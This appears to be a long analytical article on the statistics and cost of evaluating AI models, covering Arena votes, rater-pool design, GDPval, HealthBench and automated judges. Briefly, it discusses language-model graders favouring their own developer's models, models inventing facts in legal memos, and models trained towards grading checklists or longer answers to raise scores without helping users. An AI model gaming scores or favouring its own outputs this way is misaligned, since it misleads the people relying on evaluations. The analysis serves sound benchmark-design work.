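To collect more votes, Arena now turns some ordinary chats into comparisons between two random models. It began with 10% of chats in March 2026 and has included the votes in its ratings since May. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, but voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena estimates both of these new biases and corrects for them. It uses only decisive votes from these chats, so these votes help narrow the intervals but don't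 show how often users see no difference.

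## Larger rater pools: more people or more items

On Arena, almost every prompt gets a single vote, but testers who pay for ratings can choose how to spread them. The total number of ratings is $N \times K$, where $N$ is the number of items and $K$ is the number of people who rate each item. With 1,000 ratings, a tester could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or ten people rate each of 100. More items make an average score more precise, but studies of toxicity and safety ratings often recommend more than the usual one to five raters per item.

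### Splitting a fixed budget

An average score varies by chance for two reasons. Another set of items would give another average, and raters judge the same item differently. If $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the rating noise, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

The budget fixes $NK$, so the second term is the same however the tester splits the ratings. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows.

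Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with an item variance of 100 and a noise variance of 400. With 1,000 items and one rater each, the variance of the mean score is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the standard error is 0.71 points. With 100 items and ten raters each, the variance is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the standard error is 1.18 points. To reach a standard error of 0.71 with ten raters per item, the tester would need 280 items and 2,800 ratings. The formula also works for the gap between two systems on the same items, if $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of that gap from item to item.

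*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for right-or-wrong labels. To find the better of two classifiers that choose between two answers, collecting one label for each of many items is best, even though a majority vote would make each label more reliable. Suppose a single label is right 80% of the time, so that a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. If labels are right with probability $q$, the measured margin between the classifiers is $2q - 1$ times the true margin, which is 0.6 times for single labels and 0.792 times for the majority. By the inverse-square rule, the majority design needs $3 \times (0.6/0.792)^2$, or about 1.7, times as many labels as the single-label design.

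Professional translators' ratings show the same pattern. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three translators mark errors in every system's translation of 181 documents, in two language pairs. They then drew many smaller studies from these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the original study had separated. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of $n$ documents than with two ratings on each of $n/2$.

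Riley and colleagues warn that this advice may not apply to non-experts. They cite a 2015 study which concluded that each item needs at least 15 ratings from crowd workers. But that number was for scoring individual translations accurately, and a ranking of systems needs only accurate averages.

More raters per item also make sense when items are scarce or expensive. If a new item costs $c_I$ and a rating costs $c_R$, the most precise design has

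$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_R} \times \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_I^2}}$$

In the example, the noise variance is four times the item variance, so ten raters per item would be the best choice if a new item cost as much as 25 ratings. If the tester can't get more than 100 items, going from one rater per item to ten lowers the variance from 5 to 1.4. Another 90 raters per item would lower it only to 1.04.

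### When a few people rate everything

The formula so far treats every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one rater may be harsher than another on every item. If $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between raters' average scores and $R$ distinct raters share the work equally, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

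Suppose raters' averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, so $\sigma_R^2$ is 25. The standard error of the average score from 1,000 ratings then depends heavily on how many people gave them:

| Distinct raters | Ratings per person | 1,000 items, one rater each | 100 items, ten raters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.73 points | 1.97 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.00 points | 1.38 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.72 points | 1.19 points |

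With ten raters, the standard error stays above 1.58 points no matter how many items they rate.

When the same person rates two systems, that person's harshness cancels out of the comparison. Riley and colleagues found that giving all systems' versions of a document to one rater about doubled the stability of English-to-German rankings, compared with assigning the versions at random. The rater's tastes can still bias the comparison, because a translator who dislikes literal phrasing will mark down a literal system on every document.

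Such habits seem to persist in the data. When two raters ranked the systems on a single English-to-German document, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.40. Over all the documents they shared, it rose to 0.69. For English to Chinese, it rose from 0.29 to 0.85. Averaging over documents removed much of the disagreement, but more remained for German, perhaps partly because pairs of English-to-German raters had fewer documents in common.

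Testers can correct for some of these habits afterwards. Riley and colleagues subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided by the rater's standard deviation. This made rankings somewhat more stable when raters had equal workloads, and helped more when a few people did most of the rating. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses item response theory to separate the quality of an output from its raters' severity and their tendency to choose the middle of the scale. Neither method can correct a preference that all the raters share.

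Researchers can estimate all three variances from a small pilot in which several people rate the same items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends such a pilot for automated judges, but researchers originally used the method to decide how many human raters and items they could afford.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

An average may not show whether people disagree. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a different comment, and 70% of them call theirs toxic. Everyone might agree that 700 are toxic and 300 are not, or opinion might be split 70 to 30 on every comment. With one rating per comment, the two cases look the same however many comments are rated. With two ratings per comment, the raters would always agree in the first case and agree only 58% of the time in the second.

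Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to look for the best split between items and raters. They fitted these to five sets of human ratings:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 people rated for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
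- The other two sets come from questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs, with five raters per tweet.

For each simulated item, the software draws the share of people who would choose each answer, then draws $K$ human ratings from those shares. Model A's $K$ answers come from the same shares, so it matches human opinion as well as possible. Model B's answers come from those shares mixed with 30% random noise. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and $K$ from 1 to 500, with 1,000 simulated tests for each design, to find the smallest budget at which A was significantly better than B.

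They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation measures how much the model and the raters differ in how often they give each possible answer.

| Dataset | Ratings needed with accuracy (best $K$) | Ratings needed with total variation (best $K$) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
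| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

### Why the best number of raters depends on the metric

With one answer per item, accuracy and total variation contain the same information, because an answer either matches or doesn't. The two metrics diverge as $K$ grows. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, model A does so 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. With 100 answers from each, "toxic" is almost always the most common answer for the raters and for both models. A and B then get the same accuracy score, although B matches opinion less well. Total variation still separates them, because A's share of "toxic" answers is typically about 5 points from the raters' share and B's about 10.

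A budget of 1,000 ratings also covers only ten such comments when $K$ is 100. Model B would match the majority on all ten about three times in four, so the models' accuracy would usually be the same.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast with numerical ratings. Adding raters per item helped most when the metric was the average size of each model's error, while adding items helped most when it was the number of items on which model A had the smaller error. If another group of raters changes A's error on an item from 0.10 to 0.11 while B's stays at 0.12, A still wins the item, so measuring the error more precisely doesn't change the count. It does change the average error. With 1,000 items, comparisons of average error needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance.

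The best $K$ depends on the dataset as well as the metric. In *Forest vs Tree*, the best $K$ for counting wins ranged from 1 to 80 across the datasets.

### How far to trust the simulations

In the Google Research article *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that testers often need more than ten raters per item and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. The figure of 1,000 applies to a model with 30% noise and the most favourable metric, so it is too low for two leading models that perform almost alike.

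The designs that did best with total variation contain very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers eight comments, and a budget of 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers one. This is enough in the simulation because model B gets the same proportion of noise on every item and never matches human opinion better than A. Real models have different strengths, so a test with eight comments could easily favour the wrong one. The simulations therefore probably underestimate how many items a real comparison needs.

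Raising $K$ also gives each model more answers per item, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the extra human ratings. Extra model answers are usually much cheaper to collect than extra human ratings.

Other results in the same paper support a large $K$ less clearly. The confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item on the five datasets. In another simulation, based on Toxicity with 2,500 ratings, A beat B on total variation in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. A beat B on accuracy in 86%, 56% and 23% of runs, probably because the models often tied when there were few items. The evidence that extra raters hurt accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help total variation. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to check their recommendations with new ratings.

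### Following raters from item to item

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* draw new answers for each item, as if nobody rated more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and resampled real ratings together with the raters' identities. In DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations, so the researchers could draw a set of raters and use their answers to every selected conversation. In Toxicity, people rated comments in batches of 20, so the researchers drew batches first, then comments and raters within each batch.

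For comparison, they also drew raters separately for each item, which breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items. Model B again had 30% noise. One of their metrics, mean absolute error, compares the shares of each answer, much as total variation does.

| Dataset and metric | Ratings needed, raters drawn separately for each item (best $K$) | Ratings needed, raters followed across items (best $K$) |
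|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |

Ignoring the raters' identities made the tests look more powerful than they were. Taking them into account doubled the required budget on Toxicity for mean absolute error and raised it fivefold for accuracy. On DICES, the required budget stayed the same, but only because the researchers tested budgets in large steps. The p-value for accuracy still rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

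The increase in the best $K$ on DICES fits the formula with the rater term. When the same $K$ people rate every item, $R$ equals $K$, so including more people means having more of them rate each item. A tester who can assign different people to different items can include more people without raising $K$, and may not need so many raters per item. The best $K$ on DICES may be even higher than 100, since that was the highest value tested.

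Telling the models apart took many more ratings when they were more similar. When model B had 20% noise instead of 30%, the budget needed on DICES with mean absolute error as the metric rose from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings, with raters tracked across items. With accuracy as the metric, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

### When the crowd is wrong

These simulations all treat the human ratings as the truth, so they cannot show whether a larger crowd judges more accurately. Many unskilled raters may agree on the wrong answer. If each rater has a 40% chance of recognising the better of two outputs, the majority vote of 11 raters is right about 25% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 2%.

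In the follow-up to the RATE experiment, assessors agreed with the experts on 68% of translation pairs, so adding assessors should help on average. However, assessors may still share a bias about particular kinds of error.

Whether to buy a few expert ratings or many ordinary ones depends on how large a bias the ordinary raters share. Suppose an expert rating costs 7.5 times as much as an ordinary one, as in the follow-up, and has half the noise variance. Then 1,000 ordinary ratings cost about as much as 133 expert ratings. If each rating covers a new item and raters differ only by chance, the standard error in the example with an item variance of 100 is 0.71 points for the ordinary raters and 1.5 for the experts.

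If the ordinary raters also share a bias of 1 point in favour of one system, their typical total error is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5} \approx 1.2$ points, still less than the experts' error. With a bias of 2 points, their error rises to 2.1 points, and the experts are the better choice. The two groups have equal error at a bias of about 1.3 points. With ten times the budget, random error shrinks for both groups, and experts are better once the bias exceeds 0.4 points. Rater quality therefore matters more as systems converge, because the tester needs a larger budget to separate them and even a small shared bias can reverse their order.

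A tester can look for such a bias by having experts judge a random sample of the items. If the crowd's majority agrees with the experts less often as more people vote, adding raters is making the result worse.

Experts may not be the right standard for toxicity and offensiveness, because the aim is often to measure what a particular population thinks. The raters then have to represent that population. Homan and colleagues point out that significance tests estimate sampling error but don't detect a biased sample. An estimate from ten thousand raters in one country could be very precise for that country but misleading for users elsewhere.

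## GDPval and HealthBench: where to spend expert time

Judging a legal memo or a financial model takes much more expert time than judging a paragraph of translation. An expert rating in the follow-up to the RATE experiment cost about $5, while a grading in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, costs about $86. GDPval needs a new round of expert gradings for every new model. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria once, and a language model applies them to every later answer. HealthBench's design can become cheaper after a handful of models, but it measures only what the physicians thought of in advance.

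### How professionals compare work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and the computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average.

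OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. A professional needs about seven hours for an average task, but that figure is rough because the paper gives two different averages for the public set, 404 minutes and 9.5 hours. The median is 5 hours, and the longest task takes 100 hours.

To grade a model, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of which is the professional's. A model's win rate is how often the expert prefers its work to the professional's. In the first round, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time.

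The comparisons weren't completely blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

### What one model's score costs

An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people this experienced probably earn more. They ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes each, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The true totals are probably lower, because an expert who already knows a task can grade the next deliverable faster. Even at one hour per comparison, grading would take almost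 2,000 hours for each of the seven models.

These gradings could have given a more precise result if they had been spread over more tasks. If the nine verdicts on a task were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of ±2.2 points. If all nine always agreed, they would give no more information than one, and the margin would be ±6.6 points. The true margin lies between the two. Grading one result once on each of the 1,320 tasks would give a margin of ±2.7 points with a third fewer gradings. As in the previous section, more items usually help more than repeated ratings, although here experts also need time to read each new task.

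The difference matters when models perform alike. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and OpenAI's older o3 had 35.2%. The margin of error on that 3.8-point gap is between 3 and 9 points, depending on how much the nine verdicts agree, though a task-by-task comparison might reduce it. Telling GPT-5 in the prompt to check its formatting was enough to raise its win rate by 5 points.

### How often graders agree

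Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, they scored a verdict 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the human and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the grader and experts.

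The gap of 5 points is larger than it looks, because coin tosses would already agree 50% of the time. Suppose that there are no ties, that the deliverables are evenly matched overall and that graders make their mistakes independently. If an expert recognises the better deliverable with probability $q$ and the automated grader with probability $h$, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.708, \qquad qh + (1-q)(1-h) = 0.657$$

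This gives $q \approx 0.82$ and $h \approx 0.74$. By the inverse-square rule, one expert verdict is worth $(0.32/0.24)^2$, or about 1.8, automated verdicts. Automated verdicts are so much cheaper that reducing random error is not a good reason to pay for experts.

Bias in the automated grader is a better reason. The grader matched experts less well on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work, which is harder to tell from a professional's. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. A small sample of expert verdicts can correct such a bias, as the next section explains.

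Both agreement figures would probably be lower for models as good as today's. The average includes weak models such as GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts on 87.5% of those comparisons.

OpenAI also marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by the automated grader, because it has no internet access, runs only Python and processes sounds other than speech poorly. The company still recommends human experts for grading.

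### Does a win rate have an upper limit?

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among the advantages of GDPval, because testers can replace the human deliverables with the work of stronger and stronger models. But a win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, and it stops separating models well before that.

The rating formula from the section on Chatbot Arena shows how quickly this happens. Take two models that are 100 rating points apart, so that the better one would win 64% of direct comparisons. The table gives their win rates against the same human baseline and the number of gradings needed to detect the gap with 80% power, assuming no ties and independent gradings:

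| Weaker model's lead over the human baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Gradings needed for both models together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50.0% and 64.0% | 380 |
| 200 points | 76.0% and 84.9% | 610 |
| 500 points | 94.7% and 96.9% | 2,460 |

Comparing the two models directly would take only about 90 gradings, no matter how far ahead of the human both models are. At $86 each, the gradings would cost about $8,000 instead of $212,000.

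So the claim holds only if testers do replace the baseline. The new baseline should be close to the leading models, where each verdict is most informative. Testers also have to compare some older models with it so that old and new results can be placed on the same scale. They can store the baseline's deliverables and keep using them even if its developer later withdraws the model. The drawback is that a 50% win rate against a model no longer shows whether the work is as good as a professional's.

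A win rate also counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts judged about 3% of the model's deliverables in those comparisons catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and about a quarter bad but not dangerous. The largest group was acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and in 23% of cases the new experts preferred the model's. Once models win most of the time, the severity of their losses may distinguish them better than the number, and recording it takes an expert little extra time.

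Harder tasks can also restore a gap. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out the missing context. Win rates were also lower on tasks that take professionals longer.

### GDPval with models as judges

Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public GDPval tasks without human graders, under the name GDPval-AA. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone compared the deliverables in the first version, and that GPT-5.2 led. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company switched to a panel of three judges in June 2026 and set the scale so that the professionals' work rated about 1,000.

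The current version has replaced that human reference point with a model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600. Each model works in a sandbox with web access and up to 250 turns per task. One of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, then compares two anonymous submissions. The first comparisons pair models broadly, and later ones concentrate on models with similar ratings. The ratings come from a version of the Bradley–Terry method that accounts for differences in judge quality.

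In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these leading models, each at its best setting:

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 ± 26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 ± 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 ± 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 ± 27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 ± 24 |

The top five models can't be reliably separated. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Muse Wonder Full by 9 points with a margin of error of about 36, and detecting a gap that small would take about 16 times as many comparisons. More verdicts on the same submissions would eventually stop helping, because each model attempts each of the 220 tasks only once. Replacing the baseline has left room for higher scores, but it hasn't widened the gaps between the leaders.

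Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick objected to the benchmark twice. When a single Gemini model did the judging, he said the result "tells us nothing" meaningful, according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Calls Out GDPval-AA Benchmark as Uninformative*. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that he also criticised the June version for its AI judges and unclear human rating. The first objection goes too far, since even OpenAI's imperfect grader agreed with experts well above chance, but it becomes stronger as models converge. Using three judges can offset their individual biases but not a bias they share, and a shared bias towards polished slides, for example, could easily shift scores by more than 9 points.

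Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index in version 5 and now reports it separately. OpenAI illustrates GPT-6 Astra's gains in knowledge work with OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, and that Astra took about 47% less time per task.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduce a new test with harder tasks. They argue that choosing occupations by their share of the economy is a mistake, because the value of the most capable models is concentrated in a few fields. When they released the test, the best model scored only 12%.

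### HealthBench: criteria written once

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages, each ending with a user's message for the model to answer. TechRound reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it and that its grading checklists contain 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. Like the RATE rubric for translations, the checklists spell out what a careful expert would look for, but they are specific to each conversation, and no expert has to apply them.

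A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes a fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks the answer against each criterion separately. The score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible points. Suppose a checklist offers 10 points for sending the user to a hospital, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for clear wording, and deducts 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that clearly tells the user to go to a hospital but recommends the unsafe dose scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 30%.

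At half a minute per criterion, checking one model's answers by hand would take physicians about 400 hours. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as two physicians' grades agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GDPval's automated grader did worse, perhaps because judging which of two reports is better leaves more room for taste than checking whether an answer mentions a hospital.

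A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can still be biased. GPT-4.1 grades models from OpenAI, its own developer. A grader that repeats the same mistake 5,000 times may also be a bigger problem than physicians who disagree at random. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 for HealthBench to match OpenAI's original method. This keeps old and new scores comparable, but it also preserves the grader's faults and means that an old model grades much newer ones.

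OpenAI also had physicians write answers. In September 2024, the physicians' unaided answers scored lowest, but they could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians. The score counts criteria met rather than wins against a human, so models can overtake humans without reaching the top of the scale.

### The hard subset and current scores

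HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Figures that OpenAI published for seven of its older models show how differently these versions spread the same models:

| Version | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap between the two best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.0% | 59.8% | 2.2 points |
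| HealthBench Hard | 0.0% | 31.6% | 1.6 points |
| HealthBench Consensus | 82.6% | 92.8% | 1.0 point |

The hard subset gives models more room to improve, but it didn't separate the two best of these models any better. Their gap was 1.6 points on its 1,000 conversations, compared with 2.2 points on the full set of 5,000. If scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on an unpaired gap is about 2.6 points for 1,000 conversations and 1.2 for 5,000, so only the gap on the full set would be significant. The hard subset also can't rank models weaker than GPT-4o, whose 0.0% is the lowest score the method allows.

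The Consensus version is close to its ceiling, with six of the seven models scoring between 88.7% and 92.8%. Requiring two physicians to agree makes the criteria more trustworthy, but probably also selects basic ones that most models already meet.

In June 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench* listed three models between 55.8% and 57.0% on the full set. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard*, which relies on developers' own figures, listed a best score of 42.8% on the hard subset, for Meta's Muse Spark. The practical ceiling is below 100% wherever physicians disagree about what a good answer should contain, so scores near 57% may leave less room for improvement than they appear to. The three leaders may have stagnated or nearly saturated the test, and their scores alone are not enough to tell which.

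OpenAI has added HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations with clinicians about consultations, writing and research. Artificial Analysis runs each conversation four times, which is affordable because no expert has to grade the repeats. Repeating them can also reveal inconsistent answers that an average score would not show. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case.

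### When each design is cheaper

Both designs need tasks, so the comparison depends on what experts do afterwards. Let $f$ be the cost of writing criteria for one task, $g$ the price of one expert grading, $k$ the number of gradings per task for each model, and $a$ the cost of an automated grading. The two designs cost the same when the number of models is

$$m = \frac{f}{kg - a}$$

The number of tasks cancels out, because it multiplies every cost equally.

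For a test like GDPval with 220 tasks, suppose that writing the criteria takes an expert as long as doing the task, which costs $361, and that two colleagues check them for $86 each. The criteria then cost $533 per task. If an automated grading costs $1, the totals are:

| Models tested | Expert comparisons, one per task | Expert comparisons, nine per task | Criteria written once |
|---|---|---|---|
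| 1 | $19,000 | $170,000 | $117,000 |
| 3 | $57,000 | $511,000 | $118,000 |
| 7 | $132,000 | $1,192,000 | $119,000 |
| 20 | $378,000 | $3,406,000 | $122,000 |

If the criteria for a task cost as much as six gradings, and each model would otherwise get one grading per task, using the criteria is cheaper from about the seventh model onward. It is cheaper from the first model if each task would otherwise get nine gradings, as in Patwardhan and colleagues' work.

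A company choosing between two models should therefore pay for expert comparisons. Comparing the two directly on all 220 tasks costs $19,000 in total. A developer who tests dozens of versions during training needs fixed criteria, because expert comparisons would be too slow and too expensive.

The table doesn't account for the quality of the results. An expert's verdict covers everything the expert notices, while automated grading covers only the listed criteria and adds the grader's errors. The comparison also depends on the criteria staying useful. If leading models meet nearly all of them after three releases, experts have to write harder ones, and the one-time cost recurs.

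### What fixed criteria miss

If people write grading criteria before seeing the answers, the criteria can't give credit for a good idea the writers didn't have or deduct points for a fault they didn't foresee. It is possible to list every point an answer must include, but not every false statement a model might invent.

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a test of 120 private tasks, each with 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria. A memo could meet every criterion and still contain invented facts. According to Artificial Analysis, when Harvey had human experts choose between pairs of thorough answers, invented facts were one of the main reasons for their choice.

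Artificial Analysis and Harvey responded by adding a separate check. A language model lists possible false statements in the deliverable, and a second model call tries to dismiss each one by checking it against the source documents. If even one serious fabrication remains, the task scores zero. The check doesn't cover errors about the law itself.

Longer answers also have an advantage because they have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI's adjusted HealthBench score therefore subtracts 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers below 2,000. One of the GPT-5.6 models in LLM Reference's list had a raw score of 55.6% and an average answer of 1,764 characters. The adjustment adds $(236/500) \times 2.99$, or 1.4 points, giving 57.0%. First and third place on the same list are only 1.2 points apart, so the choice of penalty could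 change the order of the top models.

The scoring scheme can matter even more. Wizwand's *LLM Evaluation on HealthBench (test)* lists scores for the same models under HealthBench and an alternative called Qworld. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, trails GPT-5 by 12.8 points under HealthBench but only 0.5 under Qworld, which moves it from sixth place to second.

### Training towards the criteria

OpenAI publishes HealthBench's conversations and checklists, so developers can train models to satisfy checklists like these without using the test itself. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites research that uses rubrics as rewards in training. A model trained this way on similar medical checklists could learn to cover the usual points whether or not they help the user. This might improve its answers, since physicians chose those points for good reasons, but it would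 also make the score less informative about everything the physicians left out. In the 2025 translation contest, training on automatic scores had similarly made those scores a poor guide to Shy-hunyuan-MT's human ratings.

Expert comparisons only partly protect against tricks that raise scores. The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points mostly improved the appearance of its documents, and a developer could train for appearance too. But experts who see the deliverables can notice a new trick and start to mark it down, while under fixed criteria it keeps earning points until someone rewrites them.

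Testers can use a few comparisons to check whether a set of criteria still works. They would choose pairs of answers from two models that score equally on the criteria and have experts pick the better answer in each pair. With 100 pairs, which would cost about $8,600, the share of pairs in which experts prefer one model has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If experts prefer the same model in 65 of the 100 pairs, the criteria are missing something that matters to them, and their written reasons should help identify it. If they split evenly, any remaining difference between the models is probably too small for 100 comparisons to detect.

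## Automated judges checked against a small human sample

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. It is cheap enough to run on every item, but its errors may favour one model, as the automatic translation scores favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT. Testers can correct for the judge's average error by having people label a small random sample of the items. The corrected score is right on average, however biased the judge is. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this method reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, and usually by much less on close comparisons.

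### How the correction works

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Suppose a tester wants to know how often people would prefer model A to model B. People compare the two models' answers on $n$ random items, and the judge compares them on the same items and on $N$ others. Let $\bar{s}_n$ be the share of items on which people prefer A, and let $\bar{j}_n$ and $\bar{j}_N$ be the judge's shares on the labelled items and on the others. The estimate is

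$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_N - \bar{j}_n)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the correction. The bracket shows whether the labelled items happen to favour A more than the rest do. If people prefer A on 52% of 500 items, and the judge prefers A on 57% of the same items and on 56% of 10,000 others, the labelled items look slightly too favourable to A. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate falls to 51%. The judge's own bias towards A cancels out on average, because it raises both shares in the bracket equally.

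Giving the correction full weight can do more harm than good. If the judge agrees with people on 68% of items, the estimate of 51% has a standard error of 2.6 points, while the 500 human labels alone have one of 2.2. When the two models win about equally often, full weight helps only if agreement exceeds 75%. Testers therefore estimate the weight that minimises the variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, j)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}$$

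In the example, this weight is 0.34, and the estimate becomes 51.7% with a standard error of 2.1 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that no other unbiased estimate based on the same yes-or-no verdicts has a lower variance.

### How many labels it saves

If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Each human label is then worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, and the share of labels saved is $\rho^2$. When each model wins about half the comparisons, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

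| Agreement between judge and people | Correlation | Human labels saved | Worth of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 10% | 1.1 labels |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 1.3 labels |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% | 2.0 labels |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% | 5.3 labels |

GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 66% of the time, which would reduce the number of expert gradings needed by about a tenth. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes from Arena. That level of agreement would reduce the number of human votes needed by 13%, so detecting a win rate of 52% would take about 5,700 votes instead of 6,600.

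Disagreement between people also limits the saving. By the estimate in the previous section, even a judge that always picked the better GDPval report would match a single expert's verdict only 82% of the time, so it would save about 42% of the gradings.

The saving is smaller still when there are few unlabelled items. If experts grade 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and an automated judge that agrees with them 66% of the time grades all 1,320, the result is about as precise as 240 expert gradings. Getting the same precision from 20 more expert gradings would cost about $1,700. The automated gradings would cost $1,320 at a dollar each, and the tester would also have to run both models on 1,100 more tasks.

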